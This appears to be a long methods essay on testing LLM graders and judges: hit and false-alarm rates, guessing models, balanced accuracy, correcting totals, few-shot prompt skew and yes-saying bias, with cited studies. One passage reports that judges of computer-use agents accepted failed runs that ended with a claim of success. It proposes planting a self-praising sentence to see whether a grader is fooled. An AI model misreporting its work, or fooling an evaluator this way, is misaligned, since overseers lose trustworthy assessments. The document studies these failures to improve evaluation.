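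If the verdicts are independent and there are n of each kind, the standard error of r is √[H(1 − H)/n + F(1 − F)/n]. In the example, a single pair of reports gives 20 verdicts of each kind, so the standard error is 0.117 and the 95% interval runs from about 0.37 to 0.83. That rules out a grader that always says yes, but little else. Ten all-yes and ten all-no reports, each about a different incident, give 200 verdicts of each kind, which reduces the standard error to 0.037 and narrows the interval to between 0.53 and 0.67.

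But verdicts on the same report probably aren't independent. An odd layout could affect several of them, and if the grader answers all the questions in one call, its earlier verdicts can influence later ones, as Xie and Alanwar found. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of verdicts per document and ρ is the correlation between them. With 20 verdicts per document and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so the 200 verdicts give about as much information as 69 independent ones. The standard error rises from 0.037 to 0.063, and the interval widens to between 0.48 and 0.72.

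The value of 0.1 is only an illustration. A tester can avoid guessing it by pairing each all-yes report with an all-no report, calculating r for each of the ten pairs, and dividing the standard deviation of the ten values by √10 to get the standard error of their mean. This doesn't account for the dependence that comes from using the same 20 questions in every report. A grader that always misunderstands the question about root causes, for example, will repeat the mistake in every pair. Adding reports makes the estimate more precise for these 20 questions, but the tester needs new questions to learn how the grader does on others.

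The strictness experiment needs a larger sample. At F = 0.15, the two accounts' predictions for H − F differ by 0.09. The tester would need about 520 independent verdicts of each kind under each set of instructions to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Using the same reports with both sets of instructions would probably reduce the number somewhat.

The yes-guessing rate is easiest to estimate for bad graders. In the example, its standard error is 0.035 with 200 independent verdicts of each kind. A good grader with H = 0.98 and F = 0.02 makes four mistakes of each kind, and its yes-guessing rate, g = 0.50, has a standard error of about 0.18. But this grader guesses on only 4% of the items, so the direction of its guesses matters little.

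Perfect scores make d′ infinite, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. Gupta and Tanwisuth used a common correction that adds 0.5 to each count of yes answers and 1 to each total number of items. A grader with no mistakes then gets a d′ of 3.96 on 20 items of each kind and 5.62 on 200, so a perfect grader's d′ depends only on the number of items.

### Why repeated runs are not fresh evidence

A tester could also get 200 verdicts of each kind by running a single pair of reports ten times, but those verdicts would cover only 20 distinct items of each kind. A grader that misreads "Engineers have set no deadline" will probably misread it on all ten runs, and those ten errors would come from a single fault.

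The size of the problem depends on how often verdicts change between runs. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested models that judge whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. Rerunning the same judge on the same input at a temperature of 0.7 changed 6–9% of verdicts. Suppose two runs of the checklist grader disagree on 8% of the items in the all-no reports. A single verdict has a variance of 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275, of which half the disagreement rate, 0.04, comes from randomness between runs. Repetition can average away that part, but the other 0.1875 comes from differences between items and remains however many times the tester repeats the run.

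With 200 items, the standard error of F is 0.034 after one run and 0.031 after five. Treating the five runs as 1,000 separate verdicts would give 0.015, about half the correct value.

Repeats can instead show whether the grader guesses afresh on each run or has a fixed answer for each unread item. A yes-guessing rate of 0.875 could mean that it says yes to any given unread item on seven runs out of eight, or that it says yes on every run to seven out of eight unread items. Both give the same H and F on average, but only the first makes the verdicts change from run to run.

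### Estimates for actual graders

Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues had already fitted the guessing model to LLM graders in *Judging the Judges* (2024). Nine models answered 400 trivia questions, LLM judges marked the answers against a list of correct ones, and people supplied the reference verdicts. Thakur and colleagues write P_c for the reading rate and P_+ for the yes-guessing rate, which they call leniency bias. The yes-guessing rate was above 0.5 for ten of the 11 judges fitted. GPT-4 Turbo had a reading rate of 0.87 and a yes-guessing rate of 0.69. Llama-2 70B and JudgeLM-7B had similar reading rates, 0.66 and 0.68, but their yes-guessing rates were 0.99 and 0.19. By the formulas above, Llama-2 would have accepted about 34% of the wrong answers and JudgeLM about 6%.

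In Thakur and colleagues' appendix, the sentence before the formula for incorrect answers misprints the probability of a lucky guess as 1 − P_c. It should be 1 − P_+, and the formula itself is right. The appendix's "true positive rate" is a share of all answers, so dividing it by the share of correct answers gives H. As validation, they report that P_c correlated at 0.98 with Scott's π, a measure of agreement with the human verdicts. Both numbers come from the same verdicts, so the correlation doesn't test whether the judges were guessing.

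The judges of programming feedback that Jain and colleagues studied rank differently under the guessing account and signal detection theory. A judge with roughly the lean that most of them showed, accepting 96% of the valid feedback and rejecting 25% of the invalid, has H = 0.96 and F = 0.75, which gives a reading rate of 0.21 and a yes-guessing rate of 0.95. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 83.8% of the valid feedback and rejected 53.5% of the invalid, so its reading rate is 0.37, nearly twice as high. But d′ is almost the same for both, at 1.07 for Gemini and 1.08 for the other judge. Under signal detection theory, Gemini was stricter but no better at telling valid feedback from invalid.

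The same data show that the judges tend to make errors on the same items. All 14 judges correctly rejected the same 2% of the invalid feedback. No judge rejected more than 53.5% of it, so if their errors were independent, all 14 would have rejected at most one item in 6,000. More than a quarter of the invalid items got past all 14 judges. Adding judges is therefore a little like repeating runs, and is no substitute for adding items.

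Jain and colleagues also found that 9.7% of the judges' outputs had no usable label, mostly because of missing or mismatched fields. A tester should count these cases separately, because treating them as noes would lower both H and F and make the grader look stricter and worse at reading than it is.

A tester who knows H and F can correct a grader's totals. If a share p of the items in real documents should get a yes, the grader will answer yes to a share pH + (1 − p)F, and the tester can solve for p. This means dividing by the reading rate r, so when r is 0.21, an error of one percentage point in the observed share becomes an error of nearly five in p. Jain and colleagues used a more elaborate version that estimated the rates of all 14 judges together. After they calibrated it on human labels for five models' feedback, its largest error in estimating the share of valid feedback averaged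 1.2 percentage points, compared with 17.6 for the worst single judge. The method assumes that the judges' rates are the same for new material as for the labelled material, which is a much bigger assumption when the rates come from artificial incident reports.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave 12 open models logic puzzles with proposed solutions and asked for a one-word verdict on each solution. Ten of the models had balanced accuracies between 0.500 and 0.522, or reading rates of at most 0.044. Five of these ten accepted almost every solution, and three rejected almost every one. The other two gave a mixture of verdicts that had little to do with the right answers.

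Only 7.1% of the solutions were valid, so plain accuracy was useless for comparing the models. Ministral-3B scored 92.7% by rejecting nearly everything and Llama-3.1-8B scored 7.1% by accepting nearly everything, yet both had a reading rate of zero. Most of the models could check one clause of the puzzle at a time. When Kawada and Kellis asked them to do this, 11 of the 12 had balanced accuracies between 0.67 and 1.00. This is a good argument for checklists of narrow questions.

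The models also looked much better when they could write out their working before the verdict, with 11 rejecting at least 90% of the invalid solutions. But this part of the experiment included only invalid solutions, so a model that always answered "invalid" would have scored 100%, just as it would on an all-no report.

More recent models read much better, at least on tasks with a clear answer. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, the correct answers to hard exam questions and asked whether another model's answers matched. Average accuracy was 96.5%, although the verdicts used to measure it came partly from agreement among the judges themselves. The remaining mistakes were still strongly one-sided. On 124 items where nearly all the judge set-ups agreed, GPT-5.5's mistakes were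 all wrong rejections and Gemini 3.7 Flash's were all wrong acceptances. Longer prompts reduced the share of mistakes that were wrong acceptances from 81.3% to 52.4%, with little effect on accuracy.

Sun and colleagues' task was harder. Their judges read the agent's written reasoning and actions, along with its last five screenshots. People had labelled 1,019 runs as successes or failures, including 284 especially difficult ones. The table gives reading and guessing rates for seven of the 27 judges, calculated from the results.

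| Judge | H | F | r | g | r on the difficult runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

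Claude Sonnet 4.6 has almost the same reading rate as Claude Opus 4.8 but leans much further towards yes. Claude Haiku 4.5 leans slightly towards no.

Neither account explains these mistakes very well. The judges relied heavily on the agent's description of its work. Removing the agent's text changed 22.7% of verdicts, while altering the screenshots changed only 5–7%. The typical mistake was to accept a failed run that ended with a claim of success. A judge that accepts such a claim may have plenty of evidence for a yes, but from the wrong source, which is different from guessing at random. A tester could look for this fault in a checklist grader by adding a sentence such as "This report contains all the required information" to the all-no report and seeing whether F rises.

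The reading rate also depends heavily on the material, as the last column shows. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest reading rate of the 14 configurations on the easy cases, 0.92, but only 0.49 on the hard ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell less, from 0.88 to 0.71. Incident reports made of short, plain passages are easy cases, so a grader will probably have a higher reading rate on them than on the reports it grades in practice.

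## Mixed documents with more yes than no

An impression grader bases its answers on how favourable a document seems overall. On the uniform documents it has H = 1 and F = 0, the same as a perfect grader, so only mixed documents can distinguish the two.

### Grading by overall impression

When a report's key has 15 yeses and 5 noes, the impression grader answers yes to 75% of the items, regardless of their content. It therefore answers yes to about 75% of the items whose right answer is yes and about 75% of those whose right answer is no. Within this document, H and F are both 0.75, so H − F is zero. On average the grader gets 11.25 of the 15 yes items and 1.25 of the 5 no items right, for a total of 12.5 out of 20, or 62.5%. It scores the same on the mirrored document.

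The number of yeses doesn't reveal the problem, because the key also has 15. The tester has to compare the verdicts with the key item by item.

A real grader is more likely to read some items and answer the rest from its impression. If it reads 60% of the items, then on the skewed document H = 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.90 and F = 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30, so H − F gives the correct reading rate of 0.60. On the uniform documents, the same grader has H = 1 and F = 0, so its estimated reading rate under the guessing model would be 1.

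LLM graders do show some of this habit. Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation left between a grader's five sub-scores after a statistical model adjusted for essay quality and grader severity. It averaged 0.26 across the 12 models and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. When six cheaper models gave each sub-score in a separate call, the median was still 0.16, which is not surprising, since the grader reads the whole essay each time. These correlations are hard to translate into a share of checklist verdicts, partly because they depend on details of the statistical model. Halo for the same human raters ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 in one version of the analysis and from 0.36 to 0.59 in another.

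The tester should calculate H − F separately for each mixed document and then average the results, because pooling all the verdicts first would hide the fault. In the set of ten documents (two uniform, four skewed and four mirrored), the impression grader answers yes to about 70 of the 100 items whose right answer is yes and 30 of the 100 whose right answer is no. The pooled H − F is 0.40, which could be mistaken for a reading rate but reflects only the grader's ability to tell favourable documents from unfavourable ones.

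A single mixed document isn't enough, either. Even if the grader can't tell which items deserve a yes, H − F will vary by chance, with a standard error of about 1/√n for n verdicts. That is 0.22 for one document of 20 items and 0.08 for all eight mixed documents. The proportion of yeses in the key doesn't affect this figure, so a document with ten yeses and ten noes would work just as well for detecting the impression grader. But skewed documents also test how the total number of yeses changes with the key.

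### The straight-line prediction

If a grader has the same H and F in every document, the two uniform documents determine how many yeses it should give on any mixture. If s is the share of yeses in the key, the share of yes verdicts should be:

F + (H − F)s

The expected share of yes answers changes linearly from F on the all-no document to H on the all-yes document. A grader with H = 0.95 and F = 0.35 should answer yes to 0.35 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 80% of the items on the skewed document, which is 16 yeses where the key has 15. On its mirror, the grader should answer yes to 0.35 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 50% of the items, which is 10 yeses where the key has 5.

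The total can also be right by accident. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) give the example of a judge with H = 0.90 and F = 0.30 in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Its total is too high when the true share of yeses is below 75% and too low when it is above. On a document with 15 yeses and 5 noes, this judge would give 15 yeses on average, because it would wrongly reject 1.5 items and wrongly accept 1.5. On the mirror, it would give nine yeses instead of five. In the guessing model, the total is right when the share of yeses in the key equals the yes-guessing rate, which is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 for this judge.

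A total that misses the line by more than chance would explain shows that H or F depends on the rest of the document. But a total on the line doesn't prove they are constant. The impression grader's total is always on the line because its wrong yeses and wrong noes cancel out. A better check is to compare H and F directly between the uniform and mixed documents.

In the set of ten documents, the no version of each passage appears once in the all-no report and once in a skewed report, with the same question but different surroundings. Suppose the grader wrongly answers yes to 7 of the 20 items in the all-no report, and to 12 of the same 20 in the skewed reports. If five verdicts changed from no to yes and none changed from yes to no, the probability of all five going in that direction by chance is 1 in 32. The neighbouring items or the report as a whole probably influenced the verdicts. If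 the grader instead made fewer errors in the skewed reports, a missing fact might be easier to notice in a report that is otherwise complete. The same result could come from a grader that tends to avoid giving the same answer 20 times in a row, since it would do worse on the uniform documents than on the mixed ones.

In practice, errors do cluster. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a random selection of the ten facts on a checklist. A missing fact was usually replaced by a sentence that said something else on the same subject. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 10.4% of the missing facts as present but only 0.1% of the present facts as missing. Of its 85 errors, 25 came from five of the 130 checklist lines, which suggests that some items were badly worded or unusually hard. Errors also clustered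 within answers, possibly because the verdict on one item influenced the verdicts on nearby items, although confusing answers could have the same effect.

### Plain accuracy and balanced accuracy

Plain accuracy depends on the mix of yes and no among the right answers as well as on the grader. The table compares four graders on the skewed document and its mirror. The lenient grader has H = 0.95 and F = 0.35, and the strict one has H = 0.65 and F = 0.05, so both have a reading rate of 0.60.

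| Grader | Accuracy, 15 yes and 5 no | Accuracy, 5 yes and 15 no | Balanced accuracy on either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 87.5% | 72.5% | 80% |
| Strict | 72.5% | 87.5% | 80% |
| Always yes | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| Impression | 62.5% | 62.5% | 50% |

A tester who used only the skewed document would conclude that the strict grader was worse than one that always answers yes. Balanced accuracy avoids this because the items whose correct answer is yes count for half the score and the items whose correct answer is no count for the other half, however many there are of each. It depends only on H − F, which statisticians call Youden's J after a 1950 paper on rating diagnostic tests.

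In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend using balanced accuracy to choose between LLM judges. In one of their examples, 8.3% of 1,000 responses break a rule. Judge A catches 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the acceptable responses, while judge B catches 57% and clears 92%. B has the higher plain accuracy, 90% against 85%, but A has the higher balanced accuracy, 81% against 75%. A judge that never flagged anything would have a plain accuracy of 91.7%, higher than both.

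They prefer A because of how it would perform in comparisons between AI models. If two models' true violation rates differ by ten percentage points, a judge with H − F = 0.61 will report a difference of about six points on average, and a judge with H − F = 0.49 will report about five. In 100,000 simulated comparisons with three judges to choose from, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy ranked the models best 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for the judge with the highest plain accuracy. The simulation drew H and F at random between 0 and 1, so many of the judges were worse than guessing.

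A larger reported difference isn't always easier to detect, because the judge's errors also add noise. In another example from Collot and colleagues, 20% of responses are positive. Judge A has a hit rate (H) of 0.25 and a false-alarm rate (F) of 0.025, while judge B has H = 0.20 and F = 0. They call A the better judge because its balanced accuracy is 61% rather than 60%. But A's false alarms make its totals more variable, so B would need about 25% fewer responses to detect a small difference between two models with violation rates near 20%. Balanced accuracy therefore guards well against skewed test sets but is a poor way to choose between nearly equal judges.

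Balanced accuracy also becomes noisy when one kind of answer is rare. On a single document with 15 yeses and 5 noes, a mistake on a no item lowers it by 10 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for a yes item. Pooling the four skewed and four mirrored documents gives 80 items of each kind, which largely solves the problem.

### Estimating an unknown share of yeses

Correcting a grader's totals means using the same line in reverse. For a pile of real reports whose right answers nobody knows, the estimated share of true yeses is:

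s = (observed share − F)/(H − F)

With H = 0.95 and F = 0.35, an observed share of 80% gives a corrected share of (0.80 − 0.35)/0.60 = 75%. The formula is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after two epidemiologists who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It corrects only totals and doesn't identify which verdicts are wrong.

Lee and colleagues apply the formula to LLM judges and give a confidence interval that allows for errors in H and F as well as in the observed share. If the tester measured H on m₁ items and F on m₀ items, and the grader has judged n real items with an observed share p, the standard error is approximately:

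√[p(1 − p)/n + s²H(1 − H)/m₁ + (1 − s)²F(1 − F)/m₀]/(H − F)

Grading more real reports shrinks only the first term. If H and F are estimated from a single pair of uniform reports, which gives 20 verdicts of each kind, the 95% margin for the example grader can't fall below about 15 percentage points when the true share is 75%, or 26 points when it is 25%. With 200 verdicts of each kind, the minimum margins are about 5 and 8 points. These figures assume independent verdicts, so the real margins would probably be wider.

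Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. They measured GPT-4.1-mini's error rates as a judge on a random 10% of the human votes, then corrected its verdicts on the other 90%. Over 100 random splits, the correction removed most of the bias in six models' estimated win rates, and the 95% intervals included the true value 95–99% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. Because the splits were random, H and F were about the same in both parts, so the experiment couldn't test whether error rates carry over to different material.

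With too few labels, the formula can give impossible answers. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) corrected a judge's estimates for film recommendations with an F based on only three labelled items, and three of the four corrected shares were below zero. The formula also can't help if the judge never answers yes. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge that checks automated transaction agents flagged nothing in one set of cases, so there was nothing to correct. When such a judge does flag something, a low H makes the correction very large. The paper calculates that if a judge reports defects in 10% of cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%, and treats this as an order-of-magnitude illustration.

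*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows what can happen when H and F come from the wrong material. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from an exam benchmark, and Mistral Large judged the answers. The judge's H − F was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the uncorrected verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting them with one shared pair of error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. Measuring separate rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

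The shared correction also failed on mathematics questions, where Fiedler found no clear difference in the judge's H − F between the models. Gemma was actually 0.3 points more accurate there, but it was 4.6 points behind in the uncorrected verdicts and 8.9 points behind after correction.

Error rates measured on planted incident reports are even less likely to carry over to real ones. Suppose F is 0.35 on the planted reports but 0.50 on real ones, because companies hide their omissions better than the tester does. If the true share of yeses is 25%, the grader will answer yes to about 61% of the items and the corrected estimate will be 44%. That is closer to the truth than the raw 61% but still badly wrong, and the confidence interval won't reflect the error. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of yeses differs between the real and labelled reports, but only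 if H and F stay the same.

Zhu had an extreme case of this problem. On an easier first version of the test answers, the judges' scores correlated with the key at 0.99 to 1.00, so there were no errors to study. Anyone who took H and F from that version would have concluded that no correction was needed.

Larger planted sets don't help with this. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) notes that a larger sample would narrow the interval for its comparison, which had 48 labelled rows on each side, but would not remove the assumption that the error rates transfer. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a classifier that compared points from reviews of scientific papers had H = 0.87 and F = 0.03 on a labelled set. That set included no pairs of human reviews, but the correction was applied to such pairs too. The paper calls the assumption that the rates transfer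 to them plausible but untested.

Some alternatives to the formula start from human labels on a sample of the real material and use the grader's verdicts only to make the estimate more precise. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found these methods more efficient, according to Fiedler. In Fiedler's biology comparison they at least identified the better model, but they put its lead at about 14 points, nearly three times the true figure. Planted documents can't supply the human labels, so if a tester needs an accurate share for real reports, people will have to answer the checklist for some of them.

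### Worked examples with more yes than no

Skew can also come from the grader's instructions. Prompts often include a few worked examples, each with evidence, a question and the right verdict. People tend to choose good cases as examples, so most of these verdicts may be yes.

In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) tested whether the share of yes examples in a judge's prompt affects its verdicts. One model answered questions about short videos, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small text-only model, accepted or rejected each answer by comparing it with a reference answer. The judge's prompt contained four worked examples, of which one, two or three had the verdict yes. Two people also judged 200 answers from each of two datasets, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled their disagreements. Those answers were identical under every prompt, so only the examples could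 have changed the judge's verdicts.

The table shows the results for the four sets of examples. H and F are calculated from the paper's counts of wrong acceptances and rejections, with the human decisions as the answer key.

| Dataset | Yes verdicts among the four examples | Accepted by the judge | Accepted by people | H | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 1 | 58.0% | 56.5% | 0.73 | 0.38 |
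| NExT-QA | 2 (first set) | 55.5% | 56.5% | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| NExT-QA | 2 (second set) | 55.0% | 56.5% | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| NExT-QA | 3 | 86.0% | 56.5% | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| MSVD-QA | 1 | 64.0% | 63.5% | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| MSVD-QA | 2 (first set) | 61.5% | 63.5% | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| MSVD-QA | 2 (second set) | 66.0% | 63.5% | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| MSVD-QA | 3 | 83.0% | 63.5% | 0.90 | 0.71 |

With three yes examples out of four, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 percentage points above the human rate on NExT-QA and 19.5 points above it on MSVD-QA. With one or two, it stayed within 2.5 points of the human rate, so three no examples had no effect comparable to that of three yes examples. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tends to accept answers, so yes examples strengthen that tendency while no examples first have to overcome it. They didn't record the probabilities behind the verdicts, which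 would have let them check this explanation.

The extra acceptances were mostly mistakes. On NExT-QA, the judge wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected 7 with three yes examples, compared with 33 and 30 with one. In the guessing model, the yes-guessing rate rises to 0.92 on NExT-QA and 0.87 on MSVD-QA, from between 0.54 and 0.67. A lower threshold for saying yes fits the results slightly better than guessing does. With three yes examples, H − F was low, at 0.18 on NExT-QA and 0.19 on MSVD-QA, but d′ was 0.84 and 0.71, well within the range for the other sets.

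This judge was poor at telling right answers from wrong ones under every prompt, with H − F never above 0.36. Its totals matched the human ones with balanced examples only because its mistakes cancelled out. With the first balanced set on NExT-QA, it misjudged 82 of the 200 answers, yet its acceptance rate was within one point of the human rate. If only 20% of the answers had been right, then with the same H and F it would have accepted between 44% and 49% of them under the three prompts with one or two yes examples. The agreement with people is therefore weak evidence that the judge was unbiased, although the jump between prompts is still real.

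Ahmad and colleagues note that they used only one set of examples with three yeses and one with three noes, and that the set with three yeses also had a different mix of question types. They argue that question type can't explain the jump, because average scores for the three types differed by only about nine points. When they put a single example in the prompt, yes examples gave acceptance rates 5.1 and 7.4 points higher than no examples. That comparison is weak because it used only two examples of each kind, and on NExT-QA one of the yes examples gave a slightly lower rate than one of the no examples. They also tested only one judge and no skew stronger than three to one.

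Accuracy depends on which examples are in the prompt as well as on their verdicts. With one example in the prompt, the video system's measured accuracy on NExT-QA ranged from 53% to 71% across five different examples. With four examples, accuracy varied by only about four points among the sets that didn't have three yeses, so the jump to 82% on the full test set is unlikely to be ordinary variation between sets. Testing a second set with three yeses would give better evidence than any argument from the existing data.

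Another study suggests that graders don't always copy the balance of their examples. In *Instruction Boundary*, Ling, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave five models logic problems whose answer could be "true", "false" or "unknown". They call common answers such as "true" and "false" "tense" labels, and rarer ones such as "unknown" "sparse" labels. The correct answer to half of the problems was "unknown". The table shows how accuracy changed when they added a worked example to the prompt.

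| Model | True/false problems, without and with an example | Unknown problems, without and with an example |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 21% → 99% | 76% → 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18% → 77% | 86% → 15% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37% → 88% | 67% → 18% |
| GPT-4o | 63% → 81% | 27% → 32% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% → 54% | 52% → 54% |

The first three models largely stopped answering "unknown", while GPT-4o and Claude improved on both kinds of problem. GPT-3.5-turbo's overall accuracy rose only from 48.8% to 50.0%. Since the two kinds of problem were equally common, balanced accuracy would not have shown the change in its answers either.

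The paper says the examples in this experiment had only sparse labels. If so, three of the models moved away from the label in their example, the opposite of what Ahmad and colleagues found with yes examples. An appendix describes a similar effect, in which removing the unknown example from a set of three made the models answer unknown more often. The description of the experiment is unclear in places and all five models are now old, so it's hard to predict from these results which way a current grader would move.

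Measuring the effect directly is easier. The tester can run the ten documents three times, with one, two and three yes verdicts among four worked examples, and compare H and F. Each mix of yes and no verdicts needs several sets of examples, all from reports outside the test set, so that the result doesn't depend on one unusual example.

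## Questions reworded so that yes and no change places

On the incident checklist, yes always means that the report includes something it should. If a grader wrongly answers yes to 7 of the 20 items on the all-no report, it may be because it tends to answer yes whatever the question, or because it is lenient, crediting the report with what a good report would contain. The mixed documents can't show which, because every yes is favourable there too.

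Answering yes too often and grading too generously have different effects once a checklist also asks about faults. On "Does the report blame a customer for the outage?", a grader that favors yes will find faults that aren't there, while a generous grader will miss real ones.

A tester can check whether a grader is judging the evidence or favoring one answer by rewording a question so that the same evidence calls for the opposite answer. For example, "Does the report include the time the incident began?" becomes "Does the report omit the time the incident began?" A grader that judges the evidence correctly should answer yes to one and no to the other, while a grader that always says yes or always says no will give the same answer to both.

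| Start time | Question | Reader | Yes-sayer | Generous grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Does the report include it? | yes | yes | yes |
| Present | Does the report omit it? | no | yes (wrong) | no |
| Missing | Does the report include it? | no | yes (wrong) | yes (wrong) |
| Missing | Does the report omit it? | yes | yes | no (wrong) |

Real graders have these habits only partly. In the guessing model, the grader with H = 0.95 and F = 0.35 reads 60% of the items and guesses yes on 87.5% of the rest. On the reversed questions, it will still guess yes on 87.5% of the unread items if it is a yes-sayer, but if it is generous it will guess no on 87.5% of them, because no is now the favourable answer.

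| Report | Wording | Yes verdicts, yes-sayer | Yes verdicts, generous grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| All facts present | direct | 95% | 95% |
| All facts missing | direct | 35% | 35% |
| All facts present | reversed | 35% | 5% |
| All facts missing | reversed | 95% | 65% |

The difference can be put in one number. A reader answers yes to exactly one question in each pair, so two yeses or two noes are a contradiction. The lean, L, is the share of pairs with two yeses minus the share with two noes, which works out as:

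L = (share of yes on direct questions) + (share of yes on reversed questions) − 1

L is 0.30 for the yes-sayer on both reports and zero for the generous grader on both. A grader that always says yes has L = 1, and one that always says no has L = −1. Calculating L doesn't require an answer key, so a tester can also measure it on real, unlabelled reports.

### Balanced keys in personality tests

Psychologists have the same problem with acquiescence, or yes-saying, in questionnaires. Survey researchers put the effect at around 10%. The psychologist Douglas Jackson demonstrated it by rewriting a questionnaire on authoritarian attitudes so that every statement had the opposite meaning. Scores on the two versions should have correlated negatively, but the correlation was strongly positive. Many questionnaires now have a balanced key, in which agreement raises the score on about half of the items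 and lowers it on the others.

The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long true/false questionnaire that clinicians use to assess mental disorders, has a scale for detecting this habit. *Psychometric Functioning of The MMPI-A Restructured Form* (Pitta, 2016) describes the version for adolescents, in which the True Response Inconsistency scale (TRIN) uses 24 pairs of items with opposite content. Answering true to both items in a pair adds a point, and answering false to both subtracts one. Clinicians usually discard a record with a TRIN score of 80 or more in either direction. A separate scale, VRIN, uses 50 pairs to detect random answers.

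Pitta also simulated people who stop reading the questions. Pitta took the records of about 1,200 adolescents and replaced a growing share of the answers with "true", or with "false", until every answer was the same. The table shows the scores for the completely uniform records. On these scales the average is about 50 and the standard deviation about 10.

| Scale | All true | All false |
|---|---|---|
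| TRIN | 138.1 (towards true) | 105.9 (towards false) |
| Demoralisation | 80.6 | 37.3 |
| Somatic complaints | 62.8 | 65.9 |
| Low positive emotions | 43.8 | 86.7 |
| Cynicism | 76.9 | 32.1 |
| Antisocial behaviour | 91.7 | 44.9 |
| Ideas of persecution | 82.5 | 44.7 |

The all-true record looks like that of a deeply troubled teenager with antisocial and paranoid tendencies, and the all-false record like that of somebody unusually trusting who takes almost no pleasure in life. Both profiles result from how the items are scored rather than from anyone's personality, since "true" raises the score on most items of some scales and lowers it on others. In the same way, a grader that always answers yes will make an incident report look perfect if the checklist questions are about merits and terrible if they are about faults.

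TRIN is much less sensitive when only some of the answers are replaced. At the cutoff of 80, it flagged 78.1% of records in which half of the answers were replaced with "true", but only 25.4% when 30% were. It flagged just 32.2% when half were replaced with "false". *An Evaluation of the MMPI-2 and MMPI-A True Response Inconsistency (TRIN) Scales* (Handel, Arnau and colleagues, 2006) reported a similar earlier simulation with up to 50% of answers replaced, and supported cutoffs close to those in the manuals.

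According to *False Feigners*, uniform or random answers can look like deliberate exaggeration or concealment of symptoms, so clinicians should screen for them before suspecting anyone of faking. Testers should likewise measure how much a grader favors yes or no, whatever the question, before calling it generous or harsh.

### Which way language models lean

Early chatbots leaned towards agreement. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave three models a 50-item personality questionnaire with answers from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). For a trait such as extraversion, some items describe an extravert and others an introvert. Sühr and colleagues reversed the scores of the second group by subtracting them from 6, then defined the agree bias as:

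a = (mean score on the first group) − (mean reversed score on the second group)

Somebody who answers consistently has an agree bias a of about zero, and a program that always chooses 5 has one of 5 − 1 = 4, so L = a/4. In a sample of about a million people, the average agree bias was close to zero. GPT-4 had an agree bias of 0.6 (L = 0.15), and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both had 1.5 (L = 0.375). GPT-4's agree bias was higher than that of 89% of the people, which isn't extreme enough to rule out chance.

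Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, reached the opposite conclusion with newer models. Five models answered questions about legal texts in nine tasks, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. Each question had five wordings. The neutral one offered two options, for example whether a contract clause was "valid" or "void". The others asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, whether it disagreed, and "Don't you agree that this clause is valid?"

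In English, changing the neutral question to a plain yes/no question increased the number of answers meaning "void" (or its equivalent in the other tasks) by 31% to 203%. Asking "Do you agree?" increased it by 29% to 187%. Four of the five models also gave more noes when asked "Do you disagree?", where no means "valid". Braun concluded that the models lean towards the word no in English, whatever it means. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

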